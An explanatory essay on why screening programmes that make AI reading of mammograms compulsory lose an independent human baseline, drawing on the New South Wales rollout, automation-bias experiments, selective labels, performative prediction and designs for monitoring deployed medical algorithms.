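# Keeping an independent human baseline after AI use becomes compulsory

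## How AI use becomes compulsory and what is lost

A human baseline is a measurement of how people perform a task, or how cases turn out, without an AI system. Developers and public bodies use such measurements to decide whether to adopt an AI system, since the obvious comparison is with the people who already do the work. The comparison gets harder to repeat after adoption. If a law, a public programme or a professional standard requires the system on every case, nobody does the task without it, and the last measurement of human performance slowly goes out of date. Use counts as compulsory when law, programme policy, payment rules or liability leave no practical option of working without the system.

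Breast cancer screening is a good place to observe this because programmes have counted their own errors for years, and several have begun to use software for part of the work.

### How a screening programme measures its errors

A screening programme invites women without symptoms to have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, at regular intervals. Few of them have cancer. In the Australian state of New South Wales (NSW), 658,207 consecutive examinations in 2016 and 2017 involved 5,554 cancers, fewer than one per hundred examinations, according to Warner-Smith, Ren and colleagues in *Protocol for evaluating the fitness for purpose of an artificial intelligence product*. Like many programmes, the one in NSW used double reading, in which two people, usually radiologists (doctors who specialise in medical images), judged each mammogram without seeing each other's result. If they disagreed, a third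 reader looked at both results and decided, which is called adjudication or arbitration.

The programme calls a woman back for further tests, such as an ultrasound or a needle biopsy, if her mammogram looks suspicious. In 2023 the recall rate, the share of screened women called back, was 10.6% at first screens and 3.8% at later ones, according to *Latest BreastScreen Australia performance indicator results* from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW). Most of these women turn out to be healthy. First screens that year found about 126 cancers per 10,000 women, counting early cancers still confined to the milk ducts, or roughly one for every eight women recalled.

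Judging a reader's accuracy requires evidence of whether each woman has cancer, called the reference standard. For a recalled woman it is usually a biopsy. Nobody takes a biopsy from a woman whose mammogram looks normal, so the programme has to wait to see whether she develops cancer. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screening result and before the next screening is due. AIHW's *Performance indicator 6a* puts the interval cancer rate after a first screen at 7.3 per 10,000 women in the first year and 11.1 in the second. Not all of these are reading mistakes, because some tumours grow quickly after the screen and others do not show on a mammogram. Reviewers who re-examine the old images put more than 80% of interval cancers in these two groups.

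Sensitivity is the share of people with cancer whom a reader, or a whole programme, correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without cancer whom the reader correctly clears. For a programme, the calculation is

programme sensitivity = screen-detected cancers ÷ (screen-detected cancers + interval cancers).

The Australian screening programme's sensitivity over two years was 84.0% after first screens and 77.2% after later ones, according to AIHW's *Performance indicator 6b*. Measured sensitivity depends heavily on the reference standard. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 British mammograms, reports a sensitivity of 43.7% for the first human reader. This figure is not directly comparable with the Australian ones because it describes one reader instead of a whole programme,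 and the researchers followed the women for 39 months, long enough for many more late cancers to count as misses.

Waiting also makes the figures old. The latest Australian interval cancer rates cover women who had mammograms between 2018 and 2020, because two years must pass before the cancer registries can receive all the diagnoses and someone can link them to the screening records.

### The decision in New South Wales

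In November 2024 BreastScreen NSW, the state's screening programme, began using software to read selected mammograms. In NSW Health's announcement, *BreastScreen NSW introduces machine reading technology in an Australian first* (2024), the programme's clinical director promised close monitoring. The software, Insight MMG from the Korean company Lunit, scores each suspicious area from 0 to 100, and a threshold chosen in advance determines whether the score leads to a recall.

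About a year later the programme extended the software to every woman having her first screen. The software replaces one of the two initial radiologists (Rough, *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage*, 8 January 2026). At least one radiologist still reads every mammogram. Women cannot opt out, which BreastScreen NSW compares to being unable to choose their radiologist (*New machine reading technology*, 2024).

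The title of the NSW Government's press release, *BreastScreen NSW expands machine reading to all women*, is broader than the decision it describes, which covers only women having their first screen. First screens made up 14% of the examinations in 2016 and 2017. The programme may have begun with these women because the version of the software that Warner-Smith and colleagues set out to test could not compare a mammogram with the same woman's earlier ones.

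NSW had a large human baseline when it adopted the software. The evaluation plan was to run the software on all 658,207 examinations, substitute its result for the second reader's, and ask experienced radiologists to adjudicate new disagreements. Tracey O'Brien, head of the state cancer agency that manages the programme, said in May 2026 that the resulting peer-reviewed study showed AI-supported screening performing at least as well as established practice (Information Age, *NSW Health rejects federal concern over Korean AI*). That is good evidence for adopting the software, but the human readings in the study date from 2016 and 2017, and the women screened, the X-ray machines and the radiologists will all change.

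The results published since adoption are less informative. In its first year the software read more than 19,000 images and detected more than 130 cancers, and the NSW Government predicted that about 500 fewer women, or 20%, would be recalled by the end of 2025. Fewer recalls are good news if the women who are no longer recalled are healthy. Checking this requires a count of interval cancers, which could not be complete after twelve months. Women who had their mammograms in the week of the 2024 announcement reached the two-year mark only in late November 2026. The press release also included no comparison group of similar women whose mammograms were read by two radiologists over the same months, so a reader cannot tell how much of the fall in recalls came from the software.

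South Australia, by contrast, is running a trial that women can decline, in which participants are randomly assigned either to two radiologists or to one radiologist and the software (BreastScreen SA, 2026). The chair of a national review's advisory group had asked for something close to this a year earlier, when introducing HealthConsult's *The BSA National Policy and Funding Review* (2025), and called ways of embedding trials within the programme critical. England has begun a trial that should involve nearly 700,000 women (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). New Zealand plans to let software do one of its two required readings (Otago Daily Times, *AI use in reading breast cancer scans on way*).

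### Routes to compulsory use

Law is the most visible way that AI use becomes compulsory. European Union law requires manufacturers to fit automatic emergency braking to new cars, so people cannot buy a new car without it. Aviation rules require an autopilot for some kinds of flying. Laws can also affect professional judgement. Kentucky, for example, has required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial.

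A health agency can set programme policy without going through a legislature. In NSW an agency decided how its own radiologists would read mammograms, and for people being screened for the first time and those who read their images, the decision has the same effect as a law. An agency can make and amend such a decision quickly, for instance to keep two human readers for some women's mammograms.

Payment rules work by making it expensive not to use AI. The American public insurer Medicare paid clinics extra for mammograms that they read with computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious spots. Clinics could lawfully decline to use it, but they earned less on every mammogram if they did. They would have even less choice if an insurer refused to pay for unaided readings at all.

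Fear of lawsuits can push hospitals to use AI. Courts in England have already examined doctors' failure to use available diagnostic technology. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, cites *Marriott v West Midlands HA* (1999) as a case where a small chance of serious harm made it indefensible not to refer the patient. A hospital lawyer could apply such a case to AI well before any court had ruled on AI itself.

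AI use can also become universal without a rule requiring it. Software may cost less than a radiologist, or there may be no radiologist to hire. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has warned of a significant risk of a shortage in screening mammography. A programme that cannot fill its second reader's post can no longer have two people read each mammogram, even if its policy requires it.

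Who could preserve a human comparison depends on how AI use becomes compulsory. A legislature or health agency that requires it can write an exception into the requirement. If prices or a labour shortage force its use, nobody can grant an exception. If the pressure comes from liability, a hospital that withheld the software from some patients for the sake of measurement would carry the legal risk alone.

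### The argument from malpractice law

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), by the legal scholars Froomkin and Kerr and the computer scientist Pineau, is the most developed account of what could follow if liability makes AI use compulsory. It argues that American malpractice law could make diagnosis worse by requiring the best available diagnosis.

1. In some medical specialties, machine-learning systems will come to diagnose demonstrably better than doctors do.
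2. Malpractice law holds doctors to a standard of care, and the standard moves with technology. Once a better machine exists, a hospital that relies on human diagnosis falls below the standard and faces negligence claims when things go wrong.
3. At first a doctor and a machine together may beat either alone, because they make different mistakes. As the machine improves, a doctor who overrides it takes a growing legal risk, and the pressure is to leave the diagnosis to the machine.
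4. Hospitals then need fewer diagnosticians, and fewer young doctors train as diagnosticians.
5. The machines still need those people. Human diagnoses supply much of the data for training the next system, especially when a new kind of scanner arrives, and people have to audit the system in use.
6. Medical records fill up with machine diagnoses and with the results of treatments that followed from them. If the machine consistently gets some set of symptoms wrong and doctors act on the error, the records contain no cases in which a different diagnosis led to a better result.

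So the quality of diagnosis could stagnate or fall, and neither the machine nor an outside observer would necessarily know.

Only the second premise and part of the third concern malpractice law. The rest would follow from anything that made machine diagnosis universal, and Froomkin and colleagues concede that price alone could have much the same effect. They also suggest that countries with centralised health systems might find an administrative solution, an option open to NSW. For the United States, they propose that the standard of care require meaningful human participation in diagnosis, which they accept would be expensive. Participation may not be enough, because a doctor who reads the machine's answer and then signs the report has participated but has left no record of what an unaided doctor would have concluded.

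The economist Brad DeLong was unpersuaded by an early draft. In a 2018 post for the think tank Equitable Growth, DeLong argued that doctors cannot drop out of the process, because people define the diagnostic categories and later establish whether a patient was assigned to the right one. DeLong expected trouble only much later, when algorithms start to recommend treatments without being able to explain why.

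Much of this is correct for breast screening. A pathologist can examine a biopsy without the software's opinion, and a cancer registry records a tumour whatever score the software gave the mammogram. But the pathologist only sees tissue from women whom the programme recalled, and the software now helps to determine which women are recalled. Cancers in women whom the programme wrongly clears come to light later, as interval cancers, and a skilled reader must go back to the old mammogram to judge whether the tumour was visible. DeLong's reply is also limited because finding out afterwards who had cancer shows how often a programme with AI goes wrong, but not how often two radiologists would have gone wrong with the same women.

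Berz objects to the second premise. Under English law, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did, a test from the 1957 case *Bolam*; the 1997 case *Bolitho* added that the opinion must have a logical basis. Berz argues that a machine's better average performance does not by itself make it unreasonable to work without the machine or to disagree with it. The doctor's conduct should be judged by what a human decision-maker can reasonably understand and act on in the circumstances. A duty to use or follow AI arises only after an institution has validated and endorsed the system and doctors have enough information about it to make an informed judgement.

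This argument concerns English law, and an American court might reason differently. Still, it seems a serious problem for the claim that superior statistics alone will compel adoption. The argument is less reassuring once a health service has evaluated a product, approved it and built it into routine work, because the service has then endorsed it as an institution. If the service also explains the system adequately to its doctors, Berz's conditions for a duty are largely met. On this view, liability would reinforce a policy the service had already adopted, and would make it harder for an individual doctor to go back to working unaided.

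### Three meanings of "human baseline"

The phrase covers three different measurements.

Researchers can compare people's unaided accuracy directly with the software's by having both judge the same cases. The people don't see the software's output, and researchers check both sets of judgments against the reference standard. In the British test of Google's software, the software's sensitivity was 54.1% and the first reader's was 43.7%. The software's specificity was slightly lower than the first reader's (94.3% against 95.2%).

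Measuring patients' outcomes without AI requires a separate group whose care doesn't involve it. In breast screening, this is because no woman can go through the same screening round twice. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) summarises a randomised trial of 105,934 women by Gommers and colleagues, in which there were 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women under ordinary double reading and 1.55 with AI support.

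The present workforce retains the ability to take over if it could do the whole job tomorrow with the software unavailable. This depends on individual skill and on how many skilled people are left.

Patient outcomes depend on how people act on the software's score, as well as on its accuracy. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a study of 50,000 British women, had 22 readers arbitrate 8,732 disputed cases. With software as the second reader, the final result was no worse than with two humans, within a preset margin. The arbitrators rejected many of the software's false alarms, but they also rejected some of its correct detections, in women whose cancers appeared later.

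Each baseline helps with a different worry. Drift is a change over time in how well an AI system performs, caused by changes in the model, the equipment, the cases or the people using it. BreastScreen NSW uses software versions that do not learn while in use, which removes only one of these causes. Researchers who ran Google's software at 12 British sites, without letting it affect care, had to reset the recall threshold because the incoming cases differed too much from the earlier data. A silent failure produces no alarm and looks like normal operation to the people relying on the system. If software began to give low scores to one type of tumour, the radiologists would see only a slightly lighter workload. Skill loss, or deskilling, is a decline in people's unaided performance after working with the system. It can go unnoticed for as long as the system works.

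A check for any of these has to be independent, meaning that its errors do not come from the AI system and that nobody shaped it after seeing the system's output. Adjudication in NSW fails this condition by design, because the third reader sees the first two results, one of which now comes from the software. A person who has seen a low score may repeat the software's mistake, which makes the software look better than it is. Reusing old human judgements can bias the comparison against the software. Warner-Smith and colleagues criticise an earlier simulation by Marinovich and colleagues, which replaced the second reader with software but used the second reader's original verdict to settle disagreements between the software and the first reader. If the software found a cancer that both humans had missed, that verdict overruled it. The software could change the result only in the 5% of examinations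 that had originally gone to arbitration, and it appeared to perform worse than two radiologists.

A programme can keep one of the three baselines while losing the other two. If the remaining radiologist in NSW always records a judgement before seeing the software's score, the programme can measure unaided accuracy on every first screen. But it has no current outcomes for people screened for the first time without AI, because it uses the software on all their mammograms. It also can't tell from one good reading per mammogram whether it could find enough radiologists to go back to two, and a shortage of radiologists was one of its reasons for adopting the software.

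A programme that adopted AI because of the Gommers trial could keep the control group's figure of 1.76 per 1,000 as a nominal baseline for outcomes without AI. But it would have no unaided readings of current mammograms, and it would not know whether its radiologists, after some years with the software, could still read mammograms adequately without it.

The ability to take over can also survive by itself, at least as far as skill is concerned. Since 2011 Australian screening services have used a training test called BREAST, in which readers judge a set of mammograms and learn at once which cancers they missed. A programme could keep running such a test after software had taken over reading every real mammogram, and so learn whether its staff can still find a cancer unaided. Because the scores would come from a fixed set of old images, they would not show how the same staff would have read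 this week's mammograms, or what would then have happened to the women.

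## What cannot be measured once everyone uses the AI

A screening programme that runs software on every mammogram can still use later outcomes to measure its absolute performance, such as its sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds). Later outcomes cannot establish its relative performance, because they do not show what people would have found on the same cases by themselves. A programme that finds 85% of cancers is doing better than people if they would have found 80%, and worse if they would have found 90%.

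The software's accuracy and its advantage over unaided radiologists can change independently. If clinics bought X-ray machines that produce clearer images, software developed on older images might still find 85% of cancers, while radiologists working alone would have improved from 80% to 88%. The programme's statistics would look stable even though the software was now making detection worse. In another year, sensitivity might fall to 80% because the tumours were harder to see. If unaided radiologists would have done worse still, dropping the software in response would be a mistake.

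### The argument for a human baseline

The case for continuing to measure unaided people runs as follows.

1. Programmes adopt AI on a comparative claim, namely that they will do at least as well with it as with people alone.
2. Testing a comparative claim requires results from both ways of working, on the same cases or on similar cases from the same period.
3. Under compulsory use, every case produces a result with the AI and none produces a result without it.
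4. Nobody can reliably reconstruct the missing results afterwards.
5. Older measurements of unaided people go out of date.
6. So unless someone goes on measuring unaided people, the programme will eventually not know whether the claim still holds.

Premise 1 is weaker where a programme adopts software because it cannot hire radiologists. Without the software, the programme may have only a single reader or a long queue, so it should compare the software with that. Premise 5 is a matter of degree, because a baseline goes out of date faster in a service that has just replaced its machines.

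Premise 4 needs more defence. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that an analyst can run software on old cases at any time but cannot do the same with human decisions. Once a loan officer has decided an application with AI assistance, nobody can observe what that officer would have decided without it. The point is a little too strong for mammography, because clinics store the images and a radiologist who has never seen a case can read it years later. But by then that radiologist may have worked with the software for years, and knows that no patient is waiting for the answer. A later reading gives an estimate of unaided accuracy, which probably gets worse the longer the programme waits.

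The most serious objection is that good outcome data make a human baseline unnecessary. Women who attend screening care whether the programme finds their cancers. How well two radiologists would have done without the AI hardly matters if interval cancers stay rare, and the programme should investigate anyway if they become common.

The objection seems right about detecting a decline, but it is much weaker when the programme has to decide what to do about one. Managers who know that sensitivity has fallen from 85% to 80% still don't know whether going back to two radiologists would help. The objection also depends on the programme having good outcome data, and using AI on every case can spoil the data in several ways.

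### Why growing agreement can be bad news

The cheapest outcome data are the reports that radiologists already write, and some audits of AI products treat those reports as the truth. This can make an AI that is getting worse appear to improve. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cancers, the AI flags 850 and radiologists find 100 of the 150 it missed. Some years later, the AI flags only 750 out of 1,000, and radiologists, who have come to rely on it, find only 25 of the other 250. If the reports include every cancer the AI flagged, an audit based on them would show the AI's detection rate rising from 89% (850 of 950) to 97% (750 of 775), when it actually fell from 85% to 75%.

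| Per 1,000 cancers | At first | Years later |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI | 850 | 750 |
| Missed by the AI, found by people | 100 | 25 |
| Missed by both | 50 | 225 |
| AI sensitivity measured against human reports | 850/950 = 89.5% | 750/775 = 96.8% |
| True AI sensitivity | 85% | 75% |

The measured figure rises by seven points while the true one falls by ten. The cancers that nobody found are absent from the human reports, so they drop out of the calculation. If *s* is the AI's true sensitivity and *h* is the share of its missed cancers that people find, then

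measured sensitivity = *s* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *h*).

If people find every cancer the AI misses, the measured figure equals the true one. If they find none, it is 100% however bad the AI is. In the example, *h*, the share of the AI's misses that people find, falls from two-thirds to one-tenth. If it had stayed at two-thirds, people would have found 167 of the 250 misses, and the measured figure would have dropped to 81.8%, correctly showing that the AI had got worse. If people find fewer than about 88 of the 250, the AI appears to improve.

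The example assumes that each period has 1,000 cancers, that people confirm every cancer the AI flags, that every cancer they report is real, and that nobody adds interval cancers to the count. It also ignores false alarms. The assumption about interval cancers matters most, because a programme that waited for its registry data and found all the missing cancers would calculate the true 85% and 75%. The example is therefore an argument against using human reports as the truth, not against using outcomes.

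It also explains why falling disagreement can be bad news. When the number of cancers on which people correct the AI drops from 100 to 25, a manager could easily conclude that the software is improving, and that might be true. Measured sensitivity would also be 96.8% if the AI's true sensitivity had risen to 95.2% and people still caught two-thirds of its misses. They would then correct it on about 32 cancers per 1,000, which is hard to tell apart from 25, but 16 per 1,000 would go unfound, compared with 225 in the example.

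### How much people lean on the AI

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues) defines automation bias as people's tendency to favour suggestions from automated decision-making systems. The example depends on how large this bias is, and experiments give some idea.

The closest match is *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026). Ten readers from the NHS screening programme judged 60 mammograms unaided, and again six weeks later with software from Lunit, the company that supplies BreastScreen NSW. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. On these, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these images when readers used the software.

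If we put 71% and 39% into the formula instead of two-thirds and one-tenth, the measured sensitivity is 88.9% at first and 88.5% later. So with a realistic amount of automation bias, the AI would not appear to improve, but a ten-point fall in its true sensitivity would be measured as a fall of less than half a point, which an auditor would probably attribute to chance.

The study was small and had far more cancers than real screening, and every reader did the unaided round first. The software also helped in some cases. On healthy women whom it wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers marked as suspicious without the software and only two marked with it. The software had scored areas of that mammogram at 35 or lower out of 100.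 Readers may have taken the low scores as reassurance, which was useful here but would be dangerous if the woman had cancer.

Other experiments found effects in the same direction but of very different sizes. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, gave radiologists fake AI results for 90 chest X-rays. Without AI, the five radiologists in the analysis missed four particular cancers in 2.7% of readings. When the fake results labelled those cancers normal, they missed them in 33.0% of readings if they believed the results would stay in the patient's file, and in 20.7% if the display also drew boxes around suspicious areas on other images. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with a simulated AI that was wrong on 12 of the last 40. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*,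 a 2026 review, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

By contrast, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, puts automation bias at about 7%. Bad advice overturned correct judgements in 38 of the 560 assessments. That total includes assessments in which the AI was right, so the figure is not comparable with the others, which cover only cases in which it was wrong. Good advice also corrected 29 wrong judgements.

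Some evidence suggests that people don't always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong first opinion when that opinion came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms. It seems that people can remain sceptical of software, at least in an experiment, but a programme cannot assume that its staff will or won't.

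Automation bias is different from skill loss. A reader with only automation bias would find the missed tumours again as soon as someone hid the software's output, but a reader who had lost the skill would still miss them.

### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

A programme can use biopsies and cancer registries as the truth instead of radiologists' reports. This is much better, but the AI now influences who has a biopsy. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have returned for trial.

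D'Amour encountered this problem while advising a company that made small loans. When a loan officer had accepted an applicant the software would have refused, the repayment records showed which of them was right. But applicants the officer had refused got no loan, so there was no record to show whether the software would have been right to accept them. The officers might also have acted on impressions they never wrote down. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, a 2026 paper, treats such unrecorded information as a further complication. Without extra assumptions about the missing outcomes, it derives only a range of possible values.

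The gap is smaller in screening, because a missed cancer is usually found eventually, but it can still change which reader looks better. Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023), in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, ran Lunit's software on 249,402 Danish examinations that radiologists had originally read without it. Of the cancers that the programme had detected, the first radiologist found 84.9% and the software 79.1%. With interval cancers included, the figures were 63.5% and 63.6%, nearly equal because the researchers had set the software's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity. When they added cancers found at the next screening or in later years, the radiologist had found 31.5% and the software 35.9%.

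Only the reference standard changed. The mammograms, the first radiologist's readings and the software's threshold stayed the same. Radiologists had decided whom to recall, which led to what researchers call verification bias. A biopsy soon confirmed any cancer they spotted, but a woman flagged only by the software had no biopsy, and the flag counted as a false alarm unless her cancer appeared later.

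Once a programme adopts the software, the bias is likely to reverse. The software's flags now lead to biopsies, while a tumour that only an unaided second radiologist would have noticed is found later. A comparison based on screen-detected cancers would then favour the software for the same reason that it used to favour radiologists. Checking a cancer registry for women who screened negative removes much of the problem, but only seven of the 13 studies in the meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* did so.

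Relative performance can sometimes be measured even when selective labels prevent measuring absolute performance. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) proves this for cases in which chance determines whether the decision-maker sees an AI recommendation, and applies the result to a trial of pretrial recommendations. An example with invented numbers has two random groups of 1,000 defendants. Judges without AI release 700, of whom 100 commit a crime and 600 do not. Judges with AI release 720, of whom 100 commit a crime and 620 do not. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. But because the groups are random, each should contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime if released. The judges with AI must therefore have jailed about 20 fewer of them.

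The calculation assumes that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision. It also requires the group of cases decided without AI. If a law required the recommendation in every case, researchers could still count the 720 releases and 100 crimes, but they could not tell whether judges alone would have done better.

### When the prediction changes the outcome

A prediction can also alter the thing it predicts, an effect called performativity. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. A video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, so drivers switch to it and make it busy.

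They write D(*θ*) for the data that arise once people use a model *θ*, and Risk(*θ*, D) for the model's average error on data D. A model is performatively stable if, for every alternative *θ′*,

Risk(*θ*, D(*θ*)) ≤ Risk(*θ′*, D(*θ*)).

At a stable point, no alternative does better on the data produced under the current model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. The risk after switching to an alternative *θ′* would be Risk(*θ′*, D(*θ′*)), and the existing data generally contain no information about that. Going back to unaided people is one such alternative, so a system can appear to be the best choice in its own records when it isn't.

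Performativity is a major issue where AI predicts something that treatment can change, but a minor one for detection, because a score on a mammogram does not create or remove a tumour. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to people who are dying of cancer, because of its side effects. It uses a model to predict who will survive six months, and keeps the therapy for those with the best prospects, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the people it would have helped.

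Suppose that half the patients have fast-growing tumours. When everyone received radiotherapy, 40% of this group survived six months, compared with 60% of the other patients. After the change, survival falls to 20% in the fast-growing group and stays at 60% in the other, so overall survival drops from 50% to 40%. Yet the model appears to have improved, because its AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting half.

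A useful model can also look less accurate after adoption. If doctors give an effective treatment to the patients it identifies as high-risk, fewer of them come to harm than it predicted, and the hospital might then withdraw it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model's predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after adoption, using it has made no difference to outcomes. Either doctors treated the same people as before, or they changed treatment only where treatment had no effect. The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one.

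A careful hospital that counted deaths instead of calculating the AUC would have noticed that survival fell. It would have had difficulty knowing why, because a new drug, a different mix of patients or a staff shortage could also affect survival in the same year. For this reason van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and withholds it from others.

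### Comparing ways to monitor

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed attempt to design monitoring around performativity. Its case study is an algorithm that predicts whether a patient will need an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. A clinician sees the prediction and decides whether to book a follow-up appointment. If clinicians trust the algorithm, the patients without a follow-up are mostly at low risk. Checking predictions on those patients alone makes the algorithm's "low risk" labels look more accurate than they are, and its "high risk" labels less accurate.

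They consider three quantities that a hospital could monitor:

- The average predictive values, meaning the share of "high risk" patients who would return and the share of "low risk" patients who would not, calculated separately for each treatment option. These are easy to interpret, but an average can stay level while the algorithm gets worse for one group.
- The same values within chosen subgroups of patients. This can reveal a local problem, provided that the hospital has chosen the right subgroups and has enough data on each.
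- Overconfidence, meaning predicted risks that are more extreme than the true risks by more than a set tolerance, for any kind of patient. This is the strictest test. An alarm is harder to interpret, because the algorithm may have been wrong about some small group from the start.

The hospital can calculate each of these from ordinary records, in which clinicians choose the treatment, or from data in which chance partly determines who gets a follow-up, which makes six designs. For the predictive values, the analyst gives more weight to patients who received a treatment that was unlikely for them. A patient who had a one-in-ten chance of a follow-up and got one counts as ten patients. This weighting requires positivity, meaning that every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment. Randomisation can guarantee positivity, but in ordinary records it is more likely to fail when the algorithm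 is more accurate, presumably because clinicians then follow it almost every time.

Any analysis of ordinary records also assumes conditional exchangeability, meaning that once the analyst adjusts for the recorded information, the clinician's choice is unrelated to how the patient would have fared under either option. Nobody can verify this from the records. Monitoring the predictive values in this way also requires a preliminary period, after the algorithm is in use, to learn how clinicians respond to it. The overconfidence test requires neither positivity nor the preliminary period, and if treatment is randomised, it doesn't require exchangeability to be assumed either.

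Feng and colleagues then simulated a sudden rise in patients' risk under twelve sets of conditions, which varied the treatment option affected, the patients affected and the size of the rise. They set every design to raise a false alarm no more than 10% of the time over 4,000 patients. A naive monitor, which did not correct for the effect of predictions on treatment, was the fastest to detect the change when risk rose for everybody, but only because the predictive value had already dropped when the algorithm came into use. In other conditions it was among the slowest. Of the designs that made the correction, the overconfidence test was consistently the best at detecting the change.

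Randomising treatment sped up detection when the change affected patients with a follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected those without one, who were more numerous in the ordinary records. The researchers considered the overconfidence test on ordinary records a reasonable choice for this hospital. The result comes from a simulation in which the exchangeability assumption was true, so a real hospital would have less reason for confidence.

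All six designs measure absolute performance. Even the randomised ones vary only who gets a follow-up appointment, and do not show which patients clinicians would have chosen without the algorithm. The objection from outcome data is therefore fairly strong for drift, but weaker for worries about people's own abilities.

| Worry | Evidence that suffices | Does it need unaided people? |
|---|---|---|
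| Drift | Outcomes for flagged and cleared cases, with the same length of follow-up each year and a correction where predictions affect treatment | No |
| Silent failure | Later outcomes for cases the AI cleared, with enough cases of each type to notice a gap, or cases with a known answer inserted into routine work | No, though unaided readings could reveal a failure sooner |
| Skill loss | Repeated tests in which staff judge cases with known answers without seeing the AI's output | Yes, but not on live cases |
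| Loss of advantage over people | For accuracy, current unaided judgements on the same cases, checked against later outcomes; for patients' results, a similar group handled without AI over the same period | Yes |

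## Detecting model drift and silent failure

Interval cancers can show that a screening programme has got worse, but only about two years later. In the meantime, a programme that uses AI on every mammogram can track how often the AI flags a case and how well it does on a fixed set of old cases. Which of these checks works depends on what has changed.

### Four sources of change

The developer may update the model. A new version can score the same mammogram differently, so a threshold that suited the old version may send too many or too few women for further tests.

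When a clinic replaces its X-ray machines or upgrades their software, the images change, sometimes in ways that people hardly notice but that affect an AI system trained on the older images.

The patient population may change. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used an American collection of mammograms to simulate a gradual change in patients' ages. The AI's sensitivity fell rapidly with even a slight increase in the share of patients aged 80 or over.

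The people using the AI may also change. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) simulated the use of two commercial AI products for chest X-rays at two British hospital trusts. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the AI's findings in ten sessions over three months. At one trust, where experienced radiographers had time set aside for the task, agreement with the AI stayed level. At the other, where junior doctors fitted the task around their clinical work, agreement rose from roughly 70% to a little over 80% in the fitted model. These readers may have learned when the AI was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it. The study had no reference standard for the X-rays, so its results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

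### Three signals, from fastest to slowest

The programme can check the AI's output rate on the same day by counting how often it flags a mammogram and comparing the figure with the usual one. This doesn't require knowing who has cancer. New equipment often changes the rate because it shifts the scores of healthy women, who make up more than 99% of those screened. Because cancers are so rare, the rate hardly changes when the AI begins to miss them. In New South Wales in 2016 and 2017, there were about eight cancers per 1,000 examinations. If the AI stopped recognising a type of tumour that accounts for a tenth of them, it would flag about one fewer case per 1,000 examinations.

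A repeated test on fixed cases takes longer to prepare, but it measures sensitivity and specificity directly because the correct answers are already known. British screening readers take tests of this kind in a scheme called PERFORMS. For an AI system, such a test is the natural check on a new version, but it is nearly useless for detecting the other sources of change. Unchanged software will normally give the same answers to the same images, so it will keep passing however much the clinic's machines or patients have changed. The programme can add recent cases, but it must first wait to learn which of those women had cancer.

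Outcomes are the slowest signal but the most complete, because they capture missed cancers whatever the cause. However, the numbers are small. In a service that screens 10,000 women for the first time each year, the Australian rates imply about 18 interval cancers within two years. Chance alone could easily make that 14 or 23, so a real rise of a quarter could be mistaken for random variation. The figures may also arrive after the vendor has replaced the software they describe.

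Outcome records can also stop being independent of the AI. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices*, discuss a hypothetical algorithm that predicts nausea after surgery. Staff may be more likely to record nausea if the algorithm predicted it. They call this a circular definition, because the prediction helps create the record that later confirms it. The problem is smaller for cancer, where a pathologist examines tissue, than for a symptom that someone has to notice and record.

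### An equipment upgrade in Scotland

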